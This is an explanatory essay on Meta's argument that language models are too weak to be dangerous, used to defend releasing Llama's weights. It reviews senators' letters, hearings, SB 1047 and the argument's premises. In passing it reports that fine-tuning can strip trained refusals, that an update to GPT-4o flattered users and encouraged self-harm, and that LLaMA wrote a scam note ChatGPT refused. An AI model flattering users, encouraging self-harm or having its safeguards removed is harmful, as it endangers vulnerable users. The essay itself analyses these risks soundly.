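# The argument that language models are not dangerous, as a defence of releasing Llama's weights

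## What Llama is and what releasing its weights means

Llama is a family of language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that runs chatbots. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the main versions between 2023 and 2025. Meta let people download Llama and run it on their own machines, while OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers and offered only access to them. Critics objected that people with bad intentions could download Llama too.

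One of several replies from Meta's leaders was that language models lack abilities they would need to do serious harm, no matter who has the models. This *limitation claim* can be tested, and the models have changed a great deal since Meta's leaders first made it. Whether it was ever a good reason to release Llama depends first on what a release gives people.

### Language models and their weights

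A language model takes a sequence of words, predicts the next one, and repeats the step to generate a passage, as Meta explained in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The prediction is made by a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number, and these numbers are the *weights*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes how training produces a model's weights. The model works through a huge body of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights of its connections to improve its performance. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. The largest LLaMA of 2023 had 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are pieces of words.

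After this first stage, a model only continues the text it is given. Developers turn it into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Further training of a finished model is called *fine-tuning*. It needs far less data and computing power than the first stage, and it can add abilities or remove refusals.

Making the weights is the costly part. Developing a leading system from scratch now takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens using more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as it reported in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). The resulting weights are a set of files. At two bytes per number, 405 billion parameters fill about 810 gigabytes. Meta also prepared a version at one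 byte per number, which is half the size and fits on a single server. Someone who downloads the files gets the trained model without having to repeat that spending.

### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A *closed model* stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and people send it requests through an app or a paid interface.

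Llama is not open source in the strict sense, although Meta has always described it that way. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

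Llama's licences alone are enough to make it fail this test. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) reported that users could not use Llama 2 to train other language models, and that a company whose service had more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission from Meta. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected that Meta was offering "resources available to some users under some conditions". The Initiative's later *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* judged the next generation more harshly, partly because the newer terms shut out people in the European Union.

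Whether releasing Llama is dangerous depends much less on its licence than on the fact that people can download the weights, because someone planning a crime can ignore the terms of use. The absence of training data and code limits how thoroughly outsiders can inspect the model, which is a separate question. So when Meta's leaders defend "open source", they are defending the release of weights.

### Why release is a safety question

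*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why open-weight models are hard to manage. Most of the dispute over Llama concerns three of its points. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot reliably recall them. The developer also cannot monitor what people do with a model that runs on their own machines. Finally, anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, including to remove the refusals its developer trained into it.

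In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Even if OpenAI took the files down, the existing copies would still work.

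These features are also why people want open weights. Meta advertised that developers could run Llama in their own data centres, or even on a laptop, "all without sharing data with Meta". A hospital with confidential records has good reason to want that, but it also prevents Meta from seeing when a fraudster is using the model. Open weights help safety research too. Casper and colleagues note that outside researchers could examine DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, because its developer had released it.

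Since a release is final, the developer has to judge the risk beforehand. A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that releasing a given model is acceptably safe. The term comes from industries such as nuclear power, where operators have to make such an argument before they may run a plant. For a closed model, the argument can rest partly on what the developer will do after launch, such as watching for abuse, repairing faults and withdrawing the model if necessary. Most of these measures are unavailable for an open-weight model, so the argument has to rest on what the model can do and on the world it goes into. The limitation claim is attractive as a defence because, if no language model can do serious harm, it hardly matters that a released model can't be recalled.

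The harm in question takes two forms. *Misuse* is harm that people do using a model, as when a fraudster has it write thousands of convincing emails or an attacker has it help with malicious software. *Loss of control* is harm that an AI system does by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the second term more narrowly, for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.) A model can be far too weak to cause harm on its own and still be useful to a criminal who supplies the plan and the persistence, so evidence that a model is limited in one respect may rule out loss of control without ruling out misuse.

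### Meta's releases from 2023 to 2026

Meta announced the first model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes under a licence for noncommercial research, and Meta decided case by case which researchers could have the weights. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly across the internet, as CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The leak was an early demonstration that weights cannot be recalled once they are out. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by the policy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, with the model still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious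 actor that seeks it out".

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and this time it intended the weights to be widely available. It made them free for research and commercial use, for both the basic model and versions fine-tuned for conversation (Meta, 2023). By then it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. The decision set Meta apart from Google and OpenAI. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, recalled that OpenAI had turned away from openness that March, and that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had predicted everyone would soon see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise".

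Unlike earlier Llama models, Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, was close to the best in the world. In Meta's own evaluations it was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also ranked second of the 67 models then tracked on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, according to the group's *Llama 3.1-405B*. After this, Llama's release could no longer be defended on the grounds that it was much weaker than the closed models. The defence had to be that even the best language models of the day were too weak to be dangerous. Leading models are quickly overtaken, and Llama 3.1 405B has since dropped to 169th of 248 on Epoch AI's index.

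Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, publishing the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) also described a much larger model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters, but Meta held it back, saying it was still in training. Llama 4 disappointed, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rebuilt the company's AI work around a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

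That unit's first model, Muse Spark, did not carry the Llama name, and Meta did not initially release its weights. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the model's launch on 8 April 2026 through Meta's website and app, with a private programming interface for selected users. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

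The first of these was Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026. Meta made it by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, here Muse Spark. With 30 billion parameters, Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop. Altering such a model takes little hardware. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that a light form of fine-tuning needs a single H100 chip, and fine-tuning all the weights needs eight. The licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source one. Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, welcomed it as "markedly different from Llama" but pointed out that Meta had published only the weights and not the training data or code.

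When Meta released Glimmer, it promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 too, then its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. On 15 October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, the open-weight version of Muse Spark, after testing the model against release rules the company had by then adopted. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers working together. Meta again used its own licence, which limits commercial use. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta recommended the model for "long-horizon tasks, complex software engineering, and multi-step reasoning". Meta will find it hard to argue that language models are too limited to matter while promoting one for such tasks.

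### The people who spoke for Meta

Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, has been the most consistent defender of open weights. He announced Llama 2 in a Facebook post, wrote a public letter to accompany Llama 3.1, and published a 6,500-word essay on the day of Glimmer's release. Nick Clegg, a former UK deputy prime minister, was Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025 and argued the company's case to governments and the press.

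Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, before Zuckerberg recruited him in 2025, after Llama's original release. As chief AI officer, he leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. Muse Spark was Meta's first model since his hiring, as Kahn noted in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). He is therefore responsible for the Muse models but not for the original decision to release Llama.

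Yann LeCun made the limitation claim more forcefully than anyone else at Meta, and readers may take him for Llama's creator. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading figure at FAIR, its laboratory for long-term research, but he did not lead Llama's development. By his own account, which The Decoder reported in *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*, his part in the first Llama was "very indirect", he pushed for the open release of Llama 2, and a separate product group called GenAI built Llama 2, 3 and 4. He said this after Llama 4 had been poorly received, when he had reason to distance himself from it, but his account fits with FAIR's focus on work outside large language models. He has since left Meta. His statements about what language models cannot do are best read as a researcher's judgement of the whole technology, not as a report on tests of a model he had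 built.

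## What Meta's leaders said about weak models when they defended release

### The leaked LLaMA and the senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after LLaMA's weights leaked, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware, harassment and breaches of privacy, none of which requires a highly capable model. As one example, they said that ChatGPT had refused to write a note from someone posing as a son who needed money to get out of trouble, while LLaMA had written it.

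The senators accepted much of the case for openness, including that outside researchers find flaws in public models and that a few firms might otherwise dominate the field. But they objected that Meta could no longer control LLaMA or take it back from criminals, and that it appeared to have released the model without "any meaningful risk assessment". They also asked whether Meta had guidelines for keeping a model from the public, for example when it was "highly capable of performing particular tasks".

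Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. That is a general defence of openness, which would apply equally to weak and strong models.

### Llama 2 and Clegg's "quite stupid" models

Meanwhile, Meta's leaders were arguing about whether to open the next model, Llama 2. LeCun described the debate three years later at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. He said they discussed the question every week, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, argued vehemently for opening the model until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

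So leaders at the top of the company disagreed about the decision. The anecdote doesn't show what the opponents feared or whether anyone in the room relied on the models being weak. It is also one participant's recollection, in which he was on the winning side.

On 19 July 2023, the day after the release, Clegg argued on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that Meta's models were limited. Wendy Hall, co-chair of the British government's AI review, had said that nobody could regulate Meta's model and that releasing it was like "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this "complete hyperbole", The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* reported. He said many of the existential warnings concerned "models that don't currently exist", which could think for themselves and reproduce themselves. He said Meta's models fell far short of that and were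 in many ways "quite stupid".

*Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are…* (Taylor, 2023) gives a fuller account that includes Clegg's reason. Clegg described the models as vast databases of text that work like "great gigantic auto-fill tools". He said they guess the next word and have "no innate autonomous intelligence at all".

Clegg's point about autonomy does not answer Hall, because it is about loss of control, and Hall and the two senators were talking about misuse. A tool that only guesses the next word can still write the fraudulent note from the son.

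Clegg made other points relevant to misuse. He said 350 people had spent several months stress-testing Meta's models. He also denied that the industry was at a "T-junction" where it could still choose whether to open its models, because developers were already releasing them all the time. He said Llama 2 was safer than its rivals, but the two reports differ on which rivals he meant. The Irish Times reported that he compared it with every other language model available on the internet. Taylor quotes him comparing it only with others "which have been open-sourced", which excludes ChatGPT.

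### LeCun before the Senate

On 19 September 2023, LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its chairman, Mark Warner, opened the hearing by saying he worried that publishing the weights of highly capable models helps foreign governments as much as it helps start-ups and hobbyists.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun made a mild version of the claim that language models are limited. He wrote that they have "limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful AI systems are far from human intelligence. His example was that a child readily learns to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which no domestic robot could yet do. He defended release on the grounds that outsiders who can test a model find its weaknesses, that businesses and researchers gain tools they could not build themselves, and that openness keeps American companies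 ahead. He did not conclude from the models' limits that releasing them was safe, and he conceded that not every model "can or should be open sourced".

Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer's safety team could really understand the risks before putting a system "into the wild". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), LeCun answered by describing Meta's procedures. He said that Meta had given the first LLaMA only to researchers it had vetted, and that other developers had been releasing open language models for three years without the harm people feared. For Llama 2, he said, Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a team separate from the model's builders had spent thousands of hours trying to provoke dangerous output. Meta had also given hackers at the DEF CON security conference limited access to the model, fine-tuned it to correct faults,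 and offered rewards to people who reported new ones.

In this answer LeCun left out the leak, which had let people get around the vetting within about a week. The previous three years he cited offer some evidence, but only about weaker models than the one Meta had just released. That evidence could reassure the senators about Llama 2 only if Llama 2 was not much more useful to criminals than its predecessors.

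Later in the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff asked LeCun what he was recommending. LeCun replied that "the way to make the technology safe is to actually make it open", according to the official record, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He meant the basic technology, not every product that companies build on it. He added that when AI reached human intelligence, perhaps in a decade or two, everyone would rely on an AI assistant for information, and that it would be "too dangerous" for such a system to be proprietary.

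Warner asked whether the public should trust companies alone to judge the risks. LeCun said that was what product regulation was for. He added that good people far outnumber bad ones, have more resources, and can use AI to counter attacks made with AI. After making these points, he said flatly that current language models cannot plan or reason, but only retrieve plans from their training and adapt them, which he called "memory retrieval". He concluded that the models were too unreliable for defence work. He also warned against extrapolating the limits of current systems, because he expected systems that could plan, probably within the next decade.

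Benjamin Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University testifying alongside him, immediately disagreed. He said that people underestimate how much good military planning depends on retrieving knowledge, and that even basic language models could help with critical parts of it "right now".

The third witness, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, was not persuaded that openness was the best way to reduce harm from specific powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's choice to keep ChatGPT closed, which let the company set rules for its use. Ding agreed with LeCun that openness helps technology spread, so they disagreed mostly about control.

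### The quarrel with Hinton and Bengio

LeCun's best-known opponents were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, old colleagues with whom he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. By 2023 both were warning of severe dangers from advanced AI.

The dispute intensified around the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reported that Clegg likened the fear of AI to the "moral panic" over video games, radio and the bicycle. He said that critics were trying to outdo one another with outlandish predictions. He recalled forecasts from ten years earlier that automated vehicles would leave no truck drivers by now, and said that as far as he knew the United States was short of them. This time he was arguing from the poor record of past alarms,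 which is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts but offers no way to tell whether a particular alarm is false.

LeCun's main complaint at this time was about concentrated power. He told a fellow critic of AI companies on social media that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua" were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open research, according to the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, which reproduced the post. If the lobbying succeeded, he wrote, a small number of companies would control AI, which would be a real catastrophe. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* noted that he also thought the dangers of current language models were overblown. The two arguments are independent, because a person could fear concentrated power just as much while believing that the models were highly capable.

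Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had hinted that talk of extinction served large companies, which would find it convenient not to compete with open models. Hinton rejected this, replying that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". His warning was about where the technology was heading, so Clegg's remark that the models of 2023 were stupid did not really contradict it. Clegg would have had to argue that models would stay stupid, or that developers would stop releasing them once they weren't.

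### LeCun's interview with TIME

LeCun gave his fullest account of the matter on 26 January 2024, in an interview with Billy Perrigo of TIME. Perrigo first asked whether training language models with more data and computing power would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. LeCun said no. He said the models invent facts, do not understand the physical world, "can't really reason", and cannot plan anything except what they have been trained on. To reach human-level AI, he said, researchers would first have to build something as intelligent as a cat, and they were still very far from that.

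LeCun supported this with a calculation. Developers train a large model on about 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text. Perrigo objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge, whereas the child's eyes deliver only basic facts about a three-dimensional world. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is common sense, which people learn from experience before they can speak and which is not in text.

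He may well have been right about common sense, but the calculation is little evidence about misuse. A would-be poisoner already has the common sense that a robot needs to clear a table, but is short of technical knowledge, much of which people have written down.

Perrigo then asked whether Meta's open approach would still be appropriate as its systems became more powerful, "even approaching human-level intelligence". LeCun's "first-order answer" was yes. He argued that people would one day get nearly all their information through AI assistants, so no single company on the American West Coast should own them, just as no single company could produce Wikipedia. He said the world needed diverse assistants for the same reason it needed a diverse press.

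LeCun called much of what people said about the misuse of powerful tools "complete fantasy". He cited a new study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which he took to show that current systems did not make it easier to devise bioweapons, because they "are really not that smart". He said that developers train them on public data, so they cannot invent anything and only repeat, more or less, what a person could find with Google. Unlike Clegg, LeCun applied the limitation claim directly to misuse. This also made the claim easier to test, because it would be false if a model gave an attacker substantially more help than a search engine does.

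LeCun then limited his argument to current systems: "Now, future systems are a different story." Once systems became "super-smart", he said, society would have to weigh their risks against their benefits for science, medicine and business. It could try to keep the technology secret and hope that bad people never got it, or open it as widely as possible so that progress was fast and bad people always stayed behind. He favoured opening it. If someone built a harmful AI, he said, better-resourced people would have better ones, and "then it's my good AI against your bad AI".

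Perrigo also asked LeCun why he had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterous". LeCun said that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He argued that humans have that drive because they evolved as a social species, while orangutans, which are not social, lack it. People would set the goals of AI systems, he said, and would have no reason to include domination. When Perrigo asked what would happen if someone did include it, LeCun repeated that smarter, good AIs would take the bad one down, as police forces and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which would not exist in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, and said guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI. His argument makes the safety of open release depend on whether defenders are faster and stronger than attackers, not on whether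 language models can reason.

LeCun defended releasing current models on the grounds that they were weak, and future models on the grounds that openness would keep defenders ahead. Someone could accept the first argument and reject the second. He gave no test in the interview for deciding when a model counts as a future system rather than a current one.

Zuckerberg was more cautious in one respect, saying in April 2024 that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible. In his open letter that July, he defended release mainly on grounds other than the models' weakness.

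### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed a legal duty of care on developers, but only for models costing at least $100 million to train. According to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), the August version would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause catastrophic harm, defined as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down in an emergency. Wiener amended the bill to make clear that the shutdown rule did not apply to openly released models.

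Meta objected to the bill in a five-page letter in June 2024, its first public stand on AI regulation by an American state. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the letter's writer, Rob Sherman, a vice president responsible for privacy policy, complained that the bill put "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers and demanded safety tests for which no benchmarks existed. The newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reported a further argument, that developers would become liable for events they could not prevent and would therefore stop releasing their models openly. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-sourcing.

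Sherman said Meta shared the aim of developing "the most capable AI models" safely. In the passages that the press quoted, he did not argue that language models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. His point about benchmarks gives a reason to doubt that claim, because a developer without good tests for dangerous abilities can't be very sure that its models lack them.

LeCun argued both about the harm the bill would do and about what AI could do. In June he asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", and he predicted that without open models there would be no academic research on large models and no start-ups building on them. "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," he wrote. In September, after the legislature had passed the bill, he wrote that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do because they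 were inexperienced, naive about how hard the next steps would be, and far too confident in their employers' lead. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported that he was responding to Hinton, who had endorsed a letter in favour of the bill the day before.

More than 100 people who worked or had once worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading AI developers had signed that letter. They warned that misuse of powerful models posed "severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. LeCun could reasonably say that such people tend to overrate their employers, but they had also seen more of those companies' unreleased work than he had.

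Bengio also supported the bill, while Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li sided with LeCun (Fortune, 2024). Bengio (2024) called it a "bare minimum" for addressing foreseeable risks. He thought its demands were light, since developers would assess their own models and mostly do what they had already promised governments. But he wanted those promises to be binding, because society could not let corporations "grade their own homework". His concern was who should check claims that a model was safe, including claims that it was safe because it was weak.

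The disagreement about capabilities was over timing. In another letter, which Lovely quotes, three leading AI experts and a prominent scholar of internet law wrote that AI could be misused to attack infrastructure or develop dangerous weapons, and that such risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades". LeCun had told the Senate to expect systems that could plan, probably within a decade, and he did not claim that AI would never be capable of such things. He complained that the bill's supporters thought the next steps were easy.

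Lovely saw a tension between the opponents' claims that AI will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution and that it could not enable a catastrophe. LeCun's testimony shows a little of this tension, since he compared AI to the microprocessor and the internet. He could resolve it by saying that the great changes will come later, but then the argument that models are too limited to be dangerous would support releasing only the models that come before those changes.

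Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### From the house cat to the printing press

On 11 October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with LeCun under the headline "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat". In a passage that Mind Matters reproduces, the interviewer, Christopher Mims, asked whether people should fear that AIs would soon become powerful enough to be a hazard, and LeCun replied that this was "complete B.S." His explanation was close to the one he had given TIME. According to the interview's summary, which Clark (2024) quotes, the models predict the next word so well that they fool people, and they seem to reason when they are "merely regurgitating" their training data.

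LeCun had been comparing AI to cats for a while. That May, a researcher leaving OpenAI had called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun answered that researchers should first have "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. In both exchanges he was dismissing the fear of machines smarter than people. Neither question was about whether Meta should publish its weights, so quoting "complete B.S." as Meta's case for releasing Llama goes beyond what he said.

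Even as a general reassurance, the claim that models were weak didn't address harms that require little intelligence, such as fraud. In PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*, James Bentley remarked that a company with so much money in AI could be expected to say such things. He added that many people's worries were legal, political and artistic, and that AI doesn't have to be smarter than a house cat to replace human creative work.

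By VivaTech in 2026, LeCun had left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs. He still held that language models offered no path to human-level intelligence, but his argument for open release now relied on a historical comparison. He said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the printing press, and that language models are the same kind of technology because they spread knowledge rather than generate it. He called anyone who would block them as dangerous "a medieval obscurantist". On security, he said that email had brought spam and scams, and people had dealt with those.

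The comparison with printing repeats the central idea of the TIME interview, that a model can only pass on what people already know. But French Tech Journal reports that LeCun now granted that language models were superhuman at translation and some kinds of coding. That weakens the comparison, because a printing press can copy a manual on breaking into computers but cannot write a program to do it.

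## The argument's premises and the dangers each one covers

### The argument in full

Clegg and LeCun made the limitation claim in answers to interviewers and senators, so neither of them spelled out every step from weak models to safe release. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A released language model can do serious harm in two ways: people can misuse it, or it can act against the wishes of the people responsible for it.
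2. A model adds to serious misuse only if it gives people knowledge or skill that they could not easily get elsewhere.
3. Current language models do not, because they only repeat what is already public.
4. A model can do serious harm on its own only if it can plan and act without a person directing it.
5. Current language models cannot.
6. People who download the weights cannot add the missing abilities.
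7. Therefore, releasing the weights of current language models creates no serious danger.

The conclusion follows from the six premises, so anyone who thinks the release of Llama was dangerous has to reject at least one of them. Most of the public dispute was over premises 3 and 5, the claims that models lack certain abilities. Meta's leaders mostly took for granted premises 2 and 4, the claims that harm requires those abilities.

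Premise 2 is doubtful however weak the models are. A fraudster who poses as a son in trouble already knows how to write the note, but can write only so many in a day. A model that teaches the fraudster nothing can still write thousands. A defender of release could reply that "serious" harm means deaths on a large scale, which makes premise 2 much more plausible, since few people know how to make a biological weapon. But the conclusion would then no longer cover the fraud and harassment that Blumenthal and Hawley had asked Zuckerberg about.

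Neither Clegg nor LeCun stated premise 6, but the argument needs it because people who have the weights can fine-tune the model or connect it to other software. LeCun's technical views partly support the premise. He thinks planning requires a system of a different design, and if he is right, fine-tuning will not enable Llama to plan. His views give less support to the claim that people can't add knowledge, since people can fine-tune a model on specialist documents that were not in its training data.

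### Three versions of the claim

LeCun told TIME that language models only repeat public material, cannot plan, and are not a path to human-level intelligence. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and they bear on different dangers.

| Version of the limitation claim | What it would rule out if true | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Models only repeat what is already public | Misuse that needs secret or new knowledge | Misuse that needs speed, volume or patient explanation; loss of control by known methods |
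| Models cannot plan or act on their own | Most loss of control | Misuse by people who do the planning themselves |
| Models are not a route to human-level intelligence | Loss of control to a language model that matches people across the board | Misuse; loss of control to a system that is strong in a few dangerous skills |

LeCun reasoned that models only repeat public material because developers train them on public data. But chemists learn from published textbooks, and some go on to make compounds nobody has made before. Training a model on public data therefore doesn't guarantee that everything it produces is already public.

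A model that never produced a new fact could still help someone do harm, because that person might not be able to find a public fact, understand it or connect it with the dozen others needed to use it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from early 2024, the host suggested the better test of whether a model makes building a weapon any easier than a search engine does. LeCun replied that a growing number of studies suggested it did not. If that is right, it rules out far more misuse than the claim that models invent nothing.

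LeCun also gave Fridman a different reason not to worry about biological and chemical weapons. He said that building a weapon is much harder than having the instructions. Even with precise instructions for a rocket engine, he said, a team of 50 experienced engineers would blow up a dozen before one worked. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on models being stupid, because even a very knowledgeable model cannot do a novice's laboratory work. It applies much less to fraud or malicious software, where the model's text or code can be the finished product.

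LeCun's case that language models cannot plan starts from how they produce text, one token at a time. He told Fridman that people usually decide what to say before they choose the words, whereas a language model proceeds "without planning the answer". Fridman objected that a model with a rich enough internal picture of the world could give a profound answer even token by token. LeCun said this assumed models had such a picture, and he doubted they could get one by predicting words.

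He did accept that models could reason "in a very simple way", by generating many candidate answers and selecting the best, which he called "horribly inefficient". But inefficiency makes this reasoning expensive, which matters less as computing gets cheaper and matters little to a government or criminal group with money to spend.

Even if models cannot plan at all, a person misusing one can supply the goal, break the job into steps, notice when something fails and ask again. Jensen had made much the same point to the Senate about military planners, who could use even basic models for parts of their work. So the claim about planning bears mainly on loss of control, where no person does the planning.

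LeCun has held most firmly to the claim that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence, but this premise does the least to show that release is safe. It is a forecast about where a line of research ends, and models could stop well short of human-level intelligence and still be excellent at finding flaws in software. Loss of control doesn't require general intelligence either. A computer worm has no intelligence and can still spread far beyond what its author intended.

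LeCun's comparison of language models with cats shows that the forecast has little to do with misuse, since Llama 2 may well plan worse than a cat and still be useful to a forger. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his reasoning that a house cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections, which is roughly the number of parameters in the largest language models. Since a cat remembers, plans and understands the physical world better than those models, he concluded that they must lack something basic. The linguist Mark Liberman replied on the blog that the word "smart" covers many different abilities, and that cats can't summarise the news.

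LeCun and Clegg both now have a financial stake in this forecast. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’* reports that Clegg has invested in the company. These stakes are a reason to look for other evidence, but they don't explain LeCun's opinion, which he defended publicly well before he left Meta to start AMI Labs.

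### Clegg's answer to Hall

Wendy Hall's remark about a template for a nuclear bomb was an attack on premise 3, which is about what people can do with models. In his answer, Clegg instead defended premise 5, which is about models acting alone.

Hall did not believe in the danger he was dismissing. That October, during a House of Lords inquiry into language models, Lord Lipsey asked her about the perhaps remote possibility that AI would massacre the whole human race. She answered, "It is not going to do that, for starters" (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She called existential risks hypothetical, though possible, and said she cared more about regulating face recognition and dealing with deepfakes.

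Hall explained the nuclear remark in the Royal Academy of Engineering's interview *Professor Dame Wendy Hall FREng FRS*. She asked whether people could change open models, who was regulating the altered versions, and "what people are going to do with the models". She also complained that the press and the government were too preoccupied with the existential threat, a subject on which she and Clegg largely agreed.

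Hall was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because a nuclear bomb suggests the end of the world more readily than it suggests fake videos. Clegg did mention misuse. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, he said that Llama 2 could not generate images, let alone "build a bio weapon". That is true, but no one expected the model to build a weapon by itself. Hall had compared it to a template, which helps a person build one. To answer her, Clegg needed evidence about what people could do with Llama 2 that they could not do without it.

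In the same report, Clegg "strongly agreed" that AI needed regulation, which was Hall's main concern. But they disagreed about whether anyone could regulate a model after its developer had released its weights.

### What the byte calculation supports

LeCun's most precise support for any version of the claim was a calculation comparing text with eyesight. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 10¹⁵ bytes by eye, 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large model. Without his rounding, the ratio is about 58, because the child's 16,000 waking hours (57.6 million seconds) at 20 million bytes a second come to 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

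(TIME's transcript has 60,000 hours at one point, which must be a slip, because a four-year-old has been alive for only about 35,000.)

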